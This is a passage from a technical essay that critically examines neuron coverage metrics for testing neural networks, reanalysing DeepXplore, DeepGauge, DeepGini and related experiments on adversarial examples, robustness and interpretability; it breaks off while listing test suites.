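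Pei and colleagues cite two earlier papers in support. A 2015 paper by Yosinski and colleagues visualises what individual neurons in image networks respond to. A 2017 paper by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever describes a network that learned to write product reviews, in which a single neuron tracks whether the review is positive. These examples show that some neurons have a clear meaning, but not that most do. Pei and colleagues grant in a footnote that not every neuron matches a particular object or property. They say their drawing of a network with a neuron for noses only highlights that different neurons tend to detect different features.

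### The class-overlap experiment

As evidence for their argument, Pei and colleagues cite the overlap they measured between pairs of MNIST images on LeNet-5. The last two columns are calculated from their figures:

| Pairs | Active neurons per image | Shared neurons | Share of active neurons | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit | 84.1 | 74.2 | 88% | 26 |
| Different digits | 83.6 | 45.9 | 55% | 26 |

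The chance figure is the overlap between two random sets of about 84 of the network's 268 neurons. Both kinds of image pair share far more active neurons than that, so LeNet-5 must have neurons that respond to many different digits. The gap between 74.2 and 45.9 shows that the set of active neurons also depends on the image's class.

Pei and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage can effectively estimate how many different rules the tests activate. They reason that a network recognises different classes by different rules, but they assume this in their experiment and don't test it. They found that two inputs of the same class share more activated neurons than two inputs of different classes. This gap doesn't show that each neuron has its own feature, because a network that spreads every feature over many neurons would produce the same kind of gap.

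Even a layer that has learned nothing would do so. Suppose the weights of a ReLU layer are random, with no preferred direction and no constants. If the pixel values of two images, taken as two long lists of numbers, form an angle θ, then

```
expected share of neurons active on both = 1/2 − θ/360°
```

In a layer of 240 such neurons, each image activates 120 on average. Two images 45° apart activate 90 of the same neurons on average, and two images 75° apart activate 70. Images of the same digit usually have more inked pixels in common than images of different digits, so they form smaller angles and share more active neurons. Training probably widens this gap, but only a comparison with an untrained LeNet-5 would show by how much, and the DeepXplore paper doesn't report one.

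The experiment also compares inputs by class, not by whether the network classifies them correctly. It therefore doesn't test whether a 4 that the network reads correctly activates different neurons from a 4 that it mistakes for a 9, since both belong to the same class. A tester who only wants a suite with many classes can count the labels without measuring neuron activations.

### Statements and neurons compared

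A statement either runs or does not, while a neuron's output can take any value in a range. For a ReLU neuron, zero is a real boundary, because the neuron passes on the sum it receives only when that sum is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Sun and colleagues point out that once an input determines which ReLU neurons are active, the network's behaviour reduces to linear equations. NC at t = 0 without layer scaling therefore counts something like a branch. A threshold of 0.75 has no such meaning, because the network's calculation does not change at that value.

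Above zero, the size of an output still matters. In a small network that Sun and colleagues use as an illustration, two inputs activate the same two neurons in the first hidden layer but have different effects on a neuron in the next:

| Input | Outputs of the first hidden layer | Sum at a neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3 × 1 + 6 × 0 − 5 × 1 = −2 |
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9, 0, 0.4 | 3 × 0.9 + 6 × 0 − 5 × 0.4 = 0.7 |

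Only the second input activates the later neuron. Similarly, one line of a program can set a variable to 2 or to 200, and a later `if` can separate the two cases. Code coverage records the difference at the `if`, just as NC records it at the later neuron. But no neuron comes after the output layer. If the scores for "car" and "face" are 3 and 2.9 on one picture and 2.9 and 3 on another, both output neurons are active on both pictures, though the labels differ.

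An inactive neuron can also affect the answer, as in the earlier example where a neuron's inactivity raised the score for "car". NC is like requiring a condition to be true at least once, whereas branch coverage requires it to be both true and false at least once. This difference matters most in a network like LeNet-1, where most inputs activate every neuron, according to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*. Tests of such a network are most likely to miss inactive states, and NC does not show which ones they missed.

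Sun and colleagues designed stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC, the aviation criterion in which each condition must affect a decision on its own. One criterion requires two tests for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Between the two tests, the earlier neuron must switch on or off while the rest of its layer keeps its state, and the later neuron must also switch. They prove that a suite with full coverage under this criterion also has full NC. Their definitions allow a set of neurons to replace a single neuron, because they hold that a group of neurons can represent a feature. In their MNIST experiments, however, every set contained one neuron.

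A network's behaviour also depends on combinations of neurons, as when DeepXplore's toy network classifies a red nose as a car. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* proposes a metric that takes two neurons from one layer and a third from the next, and checks whether the tests have produced all four on-off combinations for each pair among the three. LeNet-5 has 651,720 such triplets. On three LeNet networks, 550 generated inputs averaged 98.5% NC but only 31% on the new metric.

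The same paper also compares the two metrics on ten random inputs (8.9% against an NC of 30.5%), but this comparison is less reliable. The paper gives the NC threshold as 0, yet 30.5% is exactly the average of the three scores that Pei and colleagues report for these networks at t = 0.75. Covering every combination is also not possible, because 268 neurons have up to 2^268 on-off patterns, an 81-digit number. Sun and colleagues compare covering them all to running every possible path through a program, and consider it computationally intractable.

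The last difference is that a programmer can read an unreachable line, work out why nothing reaches it and delete it, but a tester usually cannot do the same with a neuron that stays inactive. Whether a neuron is reachable also depends on which inputs count as valid, because random noise might activate a neuron that no photograph activates. Pei and colleagues restrict DeepXplore to realistic changes, such as making a whole image lighter or darker. A different restriction could make different neurons reachable, so the highest possible NC depends on the allowed inputs as well as the network.

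### Rescaling a neuron

A tester can change some coverage scores without changing the tests or anything the network does. Take a hidden ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, constant b and output h. Multiply its incoming weights and its constant by 10, and divide each outgoing weight v by 10:

```
new output          = relu(10w · x + 10b)
                    = relu(10 × (w · x + b)) = 10h
effect on next sum  = (v / 10) × 10h = v × h
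```

The second step works because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and no constant outputs 1 for the inputs 4 and 1. With weights 5 and −10, it outputs 10. If its outgoing weight falls from 0.3 to 0.03, it still adds 0.3 to the next sum. Every later neuron receives the same values as before, so the network's answers, including its errors, don't change. Any other positive factor would work in place of 10.

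The table shows what happens to the example network's scores if neuron a3 uses ReLU and a tester rescales it by 3 or by 10. On the three tests, a3 outputs 1, 2.5 and 3 in the original network; 3, 7.5 and 9 after the first change; and 10, 25 and 30 after the second. All other outputs stay the same.

| Metric | Original | a3 × 3 | a3 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, t = 0, no layer scaling | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
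| NC, t = 3, no layer scaling | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| NC, t = 0.5, with layer scaling | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| KMNC, k = 2, profiled again | 8/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| SNAC, profiled again | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| NBC, profiled again | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

NC at t = 0 without layer scaling stays the same because the factor doesn't change which outputs are positive. At t = 3, a3 passes the threshold. With a factor of 3, the top-k score (TKNC) rises because a3 overtakes a1 only on test x2. With a factor of 10, a3 ranks above a1 on all three tests, so the score returns to 2/5 but counts a3 instead of a1. NC with layer scaling follows the same pattern in this example.

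Scores on the three metrics that use the training range do not change, because profiling the rescaled network multiplies a3's lowest and highest outputs by the same factor. Its range grows from 0–4 to 0–40, and each output falls in the same section as before. If the tester forgets to profile again after rescaling by 10, all three scores are wrong: SNAC doubles to 2/5, NBC doubles to 2/10, and KMNC drops to 6/10.

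Without layer scaling, if a hidden ReLU neuron is active on at least one test, rescaling the weights can put its highest activation above or below any positive threshold. At t = 0.75, someone could therefore raise the hidden neurons' coverage to its value at t = 0, or lower it to zero, without adding a test or correcting any of the network's mistakes. A difference in NC between two networks may reflect only the scale of their weights.

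In practice, training sets these scaling factors. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which favours one choice of scale over the rest, so networks trained in the same way may well end up with similar scales. But the penalty is no reason to treat an output of 0.8 as the use of a rule and one of 0.7 as its absence.

Code coverage has a similar weakness, because the score can depend on how the program is written. The function with the faulty value 0xdeadbeef could be written on one line as `return 0 if x == 0xdeadbeef else 2 * x`. A test with the input 7 would then score 100% statement coverage instead of 75%, although the function does the same thing. A programmer can see such a line and choose branch coverage instead, but the scale of a neuron comes from training and has no meaning that a tester can interpret.

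### Do single neurons stand for features?

Evidence against the assumption that each neuron acts as a rule predates DeepXplore. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues looked for the images that most strongly activate a given neuron. For one neuron in an MNIST network, these were digits with a rounded stroke at the bottom. They then did the same for random weighted mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. The images for a random mixture had just as much in common, both on MNIST and on photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activity as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

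They judged this by looking at the top few images for each direction. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a measurement and got a different answer. They assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, such as colours, materials and objects. For each channel of a network, they found the positions where its output was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the marked areas. They counted a channel as a detector of a concept if the two areas' overlap exceeded 4% of their combined area.

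They applied this to a layer of 256 channels in AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise scenes, and then to 256 random mixtures of those channels. The mixtures detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. The mixing lost no information, because the next layer can undo it and the network then gives the same answers. In this network, at least, single channels match human concepts much better than random mixtures do. That supports counting channels, although 4% is a lenient standard for calling something a detector.

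The same experiment extends the rescaling argument to KMNC, NBC and SNAC. A change of scale doesn't affect these metrics, but a random mixture combines the values of all 256 channels, so the ranges and sections would be entirely different. A network's score on every metric in the family can therefore change while its behaviour stays the same.

Human raters agreed on a valid description for only 194 of the 256 channels in that layer, and for 57 of 96 in the first layer. Zhou and colleagues also found far fewer detectors when they trained the network with batch normalisation, a common technique that standardises a layer's values during training, even though the network was slightly more accurate (50.5% against about 50%). A training option that hardly affects accuracy can therefore affect how well the neuron-as-rule picture fits.

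Even a neuron with a clear preference may matter little to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each neuron prefers one class:

```
selectivity = (m_top − m_rest) / (m_top + m_rest)
```

Here m_top is the neuron's average output on the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its average output on all the others. A neuron that averages 8 on cars and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. The researchers then set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error grew. In a network for MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective channels tended to increase the error less.

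Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of channels better than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised images with random labels were even more fragile. Networks that work well seem to depend less on any single neuron, which weakens the case for a metric that treats each neuron as a separate piece of the logic.

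Morcos and colleagues studied only preferences for whole classes, not for finer features such as noses. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also warns that removing one neuron at a time can mislead if other neurons carry the same information. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the effect on individual classes. Removing a neuron that responds to red might therefore greatly reduce accuracy on fire engines but barely change the average over a thousand classes.

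### Superposition

Some neurons may lack a clear meaning because networks have more features to store than neurons to store them in. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network stored only the two most important ones. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It works because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

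A simplified case shows what this would do to coverage. Suppose two ReLU neurons, c1 and c2, have to represent three features:

| In the picture | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 |
| Nose | 0 | 1 |
| Window | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel and nose | 1 | 1 |

One picture of a wheel and another of a nose together reach 100% NC at any threshold from 0 up to 1, although neither contains a window. A wheel and a nose in the same picture produce the same outputs as a window, so the later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. NC cannot reveal this fault because it is already at its maximum. A metric that counted combinations would at least show that c1 and c2 had never been active together.

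Elhage and colleagues do not claim that all neurons are like this. In their account, an activation function that acts on each neuron separately encourages features to line up with neurons, while superposition works against that alignment. Some neurons in the image networks they have studied map cleanly to features such as curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. They also say it is very unclear how far the results from their toy networks apply to real ones. DeepXplore and DeepGauge used mostly image networks, where the assumption is more likely to hold.

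A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is not proof of superposition either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, stresses this and adds that the usual tools for finding hidden features can return interpretable ones even without superposition. The cause of a neuron's mixed responses makes little difference to coverage. If a neuron responds to both wheels and noses, a test with either one covers it, and the score will not show that the other is missing.

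### Neurons or learned features?

Many researchers responded by looking for better units than neurons. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Another model wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron, then used it to try to predict when that unit would be active. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar advantage for features in an image model, based on a pilot test with 100 of each.

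Other work partly restores the case for treating neurons as units of logic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how language models make a verb agree with its subject. About 100 neurons were enough to control this behaviour, and describing the model in terms of neurons was as compact as describing it in terms of sparse autoencoder features. On another task, small sets of neurons carried out recognisable steps of reasoning, such as mapping a city to its state, and changing their outputs changed the answer.

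*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 transcoders, which are trained to replace part of a language model and also use features of this kind. In the late layers, nearly half of the active features each tracked a single neuron of the original model, so the transcoders had largely relearned those neurons. The rest did not match single neurons, so counting neurons would still miss or blur much of what the transcoders learned.

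Neurons can be interpretable as a group without each one having its own rule. If subject-verb agreement takes 100 neurons together, a test that activates only one of them has not exercised the rule, and a suite that activates all 100 on different inputs may never have exercised it either. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a group of neurons as its unit. A coverage metric could do the same, but this would first require a way to find the groups.

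Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings in current use: a neuron, a direction, an element of a sparse autoencoder, and a component of a larger circuit. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes a difficulty with directions, which is that scaling all of a layer's outputs up or down keeps their direction but can still switch later neurons on or off.

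To count learned features instead of neurons, a tester would first have to train a second network, and the score would then depend on that network too. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) doesn't take a position on which unit is better, but it notes that neurons can be measured without training anything else, that researchers can remove a neuron to test what it does, and that others can repeat the measurement. These are good reasons to measure neurons, but they don't show that each neuron corresponds to a rule in the model's logic.

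### Can the count be useful anyway?

Where neurons do track features, an uncovered neuron can help a tester find gaps in a test suite. In one of the scene-recognition networks that Zhou and colleagues studied, channel 138 detects snowy mountains. If a test suite never activates it, the suite probably lacks such scenes, and the tester can add some. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable neurons in more recent image models as well. To find gaps this way, the tester needs the list of uncovered neurons, not just the coverage percentage, and someone has to check what each of those neurons responds to.

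Defenders of the metrics can also drop the claim about rules and argue only that coverage is a useful proxy for the variety of test inputs, even if nobody can say what any one neuron does. The class-overlap experiment supports this weaker claim for LeNet-5, where a second image activates more new neurons if it shows a different digit from the first. But a score of 80% then no longer means that the tests have exercised 80% of what the network learned.

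The weaker claim also doesn't explain why a tester should count neurons. If individual neurons don't correspond to rules, 268 random mixtures of LeNet-5's neuron outputs might measure variety just as well. The results of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that they would, and those of Zhou and colleagues suggest that neurons would do better in some networks, but neither group measured test coverage. As a proxy, NC is useful only to the extent that it is linked to faults, and a tester would want to know whether that link is stronger for neurons than for random mixtures.

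## Do the scores tell a good test suite from a poor one?

If a coverage score measures test quality, a suite that reveals more faults should score higher than one that reveals fewer. Checking this requires several suites for the same network and an independent way to tell which is better. Ma and colleagues, who introduced the DeepGauge metrics, used adversarial examples to judge the suites, reasoning that a suite containing inputs the network gets wrong must be better at revealing faults.

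### DeepGauge's experiment with adversarial examples

Ma and colleagues first scored the ordinary test images, 10,000 from MNIST for each LeNet network and 5,000 from ImageNet for VGG-19 and ResNet50. They then added an equal number of adversarial examples and scored the enlarged suites. The examples came from four attack algorithms. FGSM alters the whole image in a single step, and BIM takes many smaller steps. JSMA changes only the pixels that most influence the network's output, and CW searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image. JSMA could not run on VGG-19 or ResNet50.

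The table gives some of the scores in per cent. KMNC uses 10,000 sections per neuron, NBC and SNAC use the original bounds, and TKNC uses k = 1:

| Network | Metric | Ordinary images | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | KMNC | 39.7 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 50.1 |
| LeNet-4 | NBC | 9.1 | 12.2 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 10.5 |
| LeNet-4 | SNAC | 13.5 | 16.2 | 18.9 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
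| LeNet-4 | TKNC | 62.2 | 63.5 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 64.9 |
| VGG-19 | KMNC | 13.5 | 18.8 | 19.1 | – | 18.5 |
| VGG-19 | SNAC | 4.6 | 10.5 | 9.8 | – | 4.7 |
| ResNet50 | KMNC | 22.8 | 29.3 | 29.6 | – | 29.4 |
| ResNet50 | SNAC | 4.7 | 7.0 | 13.1 | – | 5.4 |

Most scores rose, and Ma and colleagues concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of detecting defects. They added that a rise in coverage does not necessarily mean the tests can find new defects.

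DeepGauge also computed DeepXplore's neuron coverage (NC) for the same suites, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. At every threshold, the ordinary and enlarged suites had almost the same score. DeepGauge takes this as evidence that NC cannot distinguish inputs the network gets right from inputs it gets wrong.

### How much of the rise comes from suite size?

Each enlarged suite contained all the ordinary images plus an equal number of added inputs. Its score therefore could not fall, whatever those inputs were. The published tables include no suite of 20,000 ordinary MNIST images or 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show how much the scores would have risen if the added inputs had been ordinary images instead of adversarial examples.

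All four attacks raised LeNet-4's KMNC by similar amounts, between 10 and 12.6 percentage points. The gains were 5.0 to 5.6 points on VGG-19 and 6.5 to 6.8 on ResNet50. The attacks alter images in very different ways, so such similar gains suggest that much of the increase came from the number of new neuron outputs rather than from how the attacks changed the images. If each neuron's outputs were spread evenly over its range, doubling a suite from 10,000 to 20,000 ordinary images would raise the expected KMNC from 63.2% to 86.5%. Real outputs are less even, but the larger number of images could still account for a gain of 12.6 points.

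For SNAC, the chance baseline is 25% for 20,000 ordinary MNIST images. Of the eight enlarged suites for LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, only LeNet-4 with JSMA scored higher, at 27.7%. CW's 10,000 images added nothing to SNAC on either network. An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of an image already in the suite, so it often repeats neuron outputs that the original produced. Adding 10,000 new ordinary digits would probably have raised SNAC more than adding 10,000 adversarial images.

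Some of the increases are too large for suite size to explain. A combined suite covers at most what its two halves cover separately, so doubling a suite with ordinary images from the same source can, on average, at most double its score. ResNet50's SNAC nearly tripled with BIM, from 4.7% to 13.1%. The effect is clearer when the bound is raised by one standard deviation:

| Network and attack | SNAC before | SNAC after | Ceiling for doubling with ordinary images |
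|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, BIM | 1.3% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| VGG-19, FGSM | 2.1% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| VGG-19, BIM | 2.1% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| ResNet50, CW | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| VGG-19, CW | 2.1% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

FGSM on VGG-19 and BIM on both large networks therefore push neurons further out of range than ordinary photographs would. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a DeepGauge metric responds to adversarial examples as such. But the CW images were also built to fool the networks, and they had almost no effect on the SNAC score. Ma and colleagues explain that CW makes smaller changes, which may disturb the network's internal activity less. If so, SNAC measures how strongly an attack disturbs the neurons, not whether the network's answer is wrong.

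NC had almost stopped rising before the adversarial examples were added. On LeNet-5 at t = 0.75, Feng and colleagues found that adding 39,705 adversarial examples to the MNIST test set raised NC only from 84% to 86%. A score so close to its limit cannot show much difference between any two large suites, and *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that corner-case behaviour can still appear after NC reaches 100%. The DeepGauge experiment didn't test whether NC would separate 20 ordinary images from 20 adversarial ones.

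A fairer comparison would keep the suite size fixed, for instance by comparing 10,000 ordinary images with a mix of 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 adversarial images. It would also need a third suite with random noise of the same strength in place of the adversarial changes, using only noisy images that the network still classifies correctly. If the noisy suite scored as high as the adversarial one, the metric would be responding to the alteration and not to the errors.

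### Are the faults in the uncovered regions?

Even when suite size is controlled, adversarial examples are an awkward test of coverage because they are already known to expose faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. They concluded that the fault detection earlier papers credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for adversarial inputs.

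With 10,000 sections for each of LeNet-5's 268 neurons, KMNC has 2.68 million sections to cover. If adversarial examples are present in nearly all of these sections, including those that ordinary images have already covered, then covering a section is little evidence that it is free of faults. A tester could reach every section with inputs that the network handles correctly, and an attack could still find a wrong answer near almost any of those inputs. Coverage would be a good guide to faults if they were concentrated in sections that the tests had missed.

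This objection is weaker for faults that are less evenly spread. A steering network might fail only on wet roads at night, and a suite without such images would miss the fault. Coverage could help there if those images produced neuron outputs that the others did not. Experiments limited to adversarial examples can't show whether that happens.

### Robust networks and high scores

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a link between coverage and robustness, meaning how well a network withstands small changes to its inputs. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, using 14 designs. They attacked each network with three algorithms and retrained it three times, each time adding the adversarial examples from one attack to the training data. This gave them 100 networks, including the original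 25, and the experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

One of their measures of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates how large a change to an input has to be before it can alter the network's answer. A higher score means a more robust network. To compare it with coverage, they used Kendall's rank correlation:

```
τ = share of pairs of networks that both measures put in the same order
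    − share of pairs that they put in opposite orders
```

The τ between NC and the CLEVER scores ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. Ignoring ties, a τ of −0.29 means that the network with higher NC was more robust in only about 35% of pairs of networks. KMNC and TKNC also had negative correlations on CIFAR-10. The only positive correlation was a weak one between SNAC and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, none of the DeepGauge metrics correlated significantly with robustness.

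Dong and colleagues ran the same test suite on all the networks for a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. The results therefore do not show that coverage fails to tell a good suite from a poor one. A similar study of ordinary software would run one suite on a hundred programs and check whether those with higher coverage had fewer bugs. The negative correlation for NC may just reflect a difference between network designs. Dong and colleagues found that the correlations varied with the design, and that GoogLeNet-type networks often gave the opposite result to the others. The study does rule out treating a high coverage score as a sign that a network is robust.

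Dong and colleagues came closer to comparing suites when they measured how much adding the adversarial examples to the test set raised coverage, and how much more robust the network became after retraining. They found no correlation between the two gains for any metric, except a negative one for TKNC on CIFAR-10. They point out that fixing a bug definitely improves a program, but retraining can produce a rather different network, whose robustness depends on more than the added examples. A test suite that reveals many faults could therefore still be poor material for retraining.

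They also found that NC, KMNC and TKNC tended to rise and fall together from network to network. NBC and SNAC were correlated with each other but had no correlation, or a weak negative one, with the other three. The five scores are therefore closer to two separate measurements than to five. A more encouraging result for NBC and SNAC is that they rose more when the adversarial examples were hard to undo by blurring the image. This fits the DeepGauge results, in which the attack with the smallest changes had the least effect on SNAC.

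Other studies of the suites themselves reached mixed conclusions. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* evaluated several metrics with its DNNCov tool and found many of them insensitive to how varied a suite's inputs were and how well it detected defects. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) were more positive in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*. They found that structural and non-structural metrics complement each other, and they identified practical uses for the existing metrics. Their conclusion favours combining several kinds of measurement over relying on a single neuron coverage score.

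### Ranking single tests

Labelling test images is expensive, so testers want to label first the images that the network is most likely to get wrong. Feng and colleagues ranked tests by coverage and compared the results with those of their own method, DeepGini. They counted any misclassified image as a fault, including unaltered ones.

DeepGini uses only the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels:

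```
score = 1 − (p1² + p2² + ... + pN²)
```

An image scores 0.64 if the network gives its three possible labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.34 if the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The method ranks the first image higher because the network's prediction is less certain. An image that the network misclassifies with high confidence would come near the end of the list, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty is not always a sign of error.

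They judged each ranking by how early the misclassified images appeared. The measure, rescaled, is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for the worst, and a random order should score about 0.5. The table shows the results for the 10,000 ordinary MNIST images on LeNet-5. The coverage methods order the images by added coverage for as long as any image still adds some:

| Method | Images chosen before coverage stops rising | Ranking score |
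|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | – | 0.984 |
| SNAC, original bound | 35 | 0.639 |
| NC, t = 0 | 1 | 0.638 |
| NBC, original bounds | 38 | 0.638 |
| KMNC, k = 1,000 | 8,814 | 0.599 |
| NC, t = 0.75 | 22 | 0.384 |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 86 | 0.023 |

DeepGini clearly wins, but several of the coverage scores are weak evidence about coverage. Once no remaining image can add coverage, the program ranks the rest by their individual coverage. Most of these tie under TKNC, NBC and SNAC, because single images rarely differ on these metrics. Under NC at t = 0, the whole set ties because any single image apparently reaches 100%.

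Feng and colleagues write that they order tied tests at random, which should give about 0.5, not 0.638 or 0.023. Their program may instead have kept the order in which it loaded the images, or introduced some other order by accident. TKNC's result of 0.023 cannot come from the metric, since 9,914 of the 10,000 images are tied. Feng and colleagues conclude that random ranking outperforms TKNC and that the metric could mislead testers, but the experiment supports only the claim that TKNC cannot rank most of the images.

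SNAC and NC at t = 0 had nearly identical scores. If both rankings ordered ties the same way, SNAC differed only in moving the few images with out-of-range outputs to the front, which changed the score by about 0.001. The score would have risen by about 0.03 if those images had included even a tenth of LeNet-5's errors. So on this network, out-of-range outputs on ordinary digits were hardly ever a sign of a mistake, which counts against the main reason for measuring SNAC.

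NC at t = 0.75 has fewer ties, and its score of 0.384 is below chance. LeNet-5 made fewer mistakes on images that activated many neurons than on images that activated few. KMNC also produced a real ranking, since 8,814 images each added at least one section. Its score of 0.599 is somewhat better than chance, but part of that advantage could again come from how the program broke ties.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked images were useful for retraining. They split a set of adversarial examples in two, retrained each network with the top-ranked 10% of one half, and measured its accuracy on the other half. Averaged over eight combinations of network and dataset, accuracy was between 0.83 and 0.85 with the coverage rankings and 0.96 with DeepGini.

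A metric that ranks individual tests poorly could still be good at scoring test suites, because how much coverage a test adds depends on what the other tests have covered.

### Coverage during training

If faults occur in parts of a neuron's range that training did not exercise, exercising more of that range during training should make the network more robust. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) tested this idea in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*. None of the DeepXplore or DeepGauge metrics suited their purpose, because a training procedure needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and a count of covered sections changes in jumps. They designed a score that rises as the distribution of each neuron's outputs, measured before the activation function, gets closer to an even spread over a fixed range. Like KMNC, this score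 rewards outputs throughout the range, but it does not divide the range into sections.

They trained some networks to raise this score while learning their task, and others in the usual way. For comparison, they also trained networks on adversarial examples from PGD, a strong attack that takes many small steps. The table shows each network's accuracy on images altered by PGD, with its accuracy on unaltered images in parentheses:

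| Dataset | Usual training | Training for coverage | Training on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.24 (0.95) | 0.47 (0.95) | 0.88 (0.93) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.07 (0.93) | 0.18 (0.92) | 0.91 (0.86) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.13 (0.82) | 0.28 (0.81) | 0.71 (0.79) |

Training for coverage roughly doubled accuracy under attack, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. This supports the general idea that unused parts of a neuron's range are a weakness. But training directly on adversarial examples worked much better, and combining the two never did better than adversarial training alone. Piat and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage is not a relevant metric for measuring or improving robustness.

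Their data support the second half of that conclusion better than the first, because they changed the networks and measured robustness but did not score competing test suites. Spreading out a neuron's outputs may also improve robustness for reasons unrelated to untested behaviour, since Piat and colleagues describe coverage as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps training from settling on fragile weights.

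In one comparison relevant to testing, they altered images to raise the coverage score, without aiming for wrong answers, and ran them on networks trained in the usual way. The altered images reached less-used parts of the neurons' ranges, but accuracy fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 on house numbers, from 0.93 to 0.91 on clothing and from 0.82 to 0.81 on photographs.

### What should a coverage criterion look like?

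Researchers also disagree about what properties a metric needs before such experiments are worth running. Yuan and colleagues proposed eight requirements and designed a metric, Neural Coverage (NLC), to meet them all. The requirements include describing a neuron's continuous output precisely, accounting for how neurons vary together, and having no settings for the tester to choose. The DeepXplore and DeepGauge metrics fail several of the eight.

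Kim and colleagues reply that NLC lacks three properties of a coverage criterion: a score that never falls as the suite grows, independence from the order of the tests, and a known maximum. They computed NLC on the same test set in 20 random orders. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. If one suite of photographs scores 5% higher than another on NLC, the difference could therefore come from the order of the tests.

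Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the NLC total in every network they tested. NLC adds up the layers' values, so a layer with large outputs can dominate the total. They recommend reporting each layer separately, as coverage tools for ordinary software report each file. This would also be useful for NC and the DeepGauge percentages, where layers with many neurons dominate. But one suite may score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, in which case neither is better overall.

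Kim and colleagues accept that, apart from its problem with order, NLC may still be useful for guiding test generation or comparing suites. They think a continuous measure with the properties they want, perhaps one based on volume, may be possible, but they expect it to be hard to compute and interpret.

A score is easier to use if it never falls as the suite grows, ignores the order of the tests and has a maximum of 100%, but these properties don't make it informative about faults. The share of labels that appear at least once in a suite has all three, and ten MNIST images, one of each digit, can bring it to 100%.

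### Which suite is really better?

To show that NLC is better than the older metrics, Yuan and colleagues decided in advance which suites deserved higher scores and checked which metrics agreed. Kim and colleagues dispute several of these judgements. The suites were:

| Suite | Contents |
|---|---|
| Test | 10,000 ordinary test images |
| ×1 | 10,000 noisy copies of 100 test images |
| ×10 | 100,000 noisy copies of 100 test images |
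| PGD and CW | Adversarial examples from two attacks |
| AP | 1,000 test images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers |

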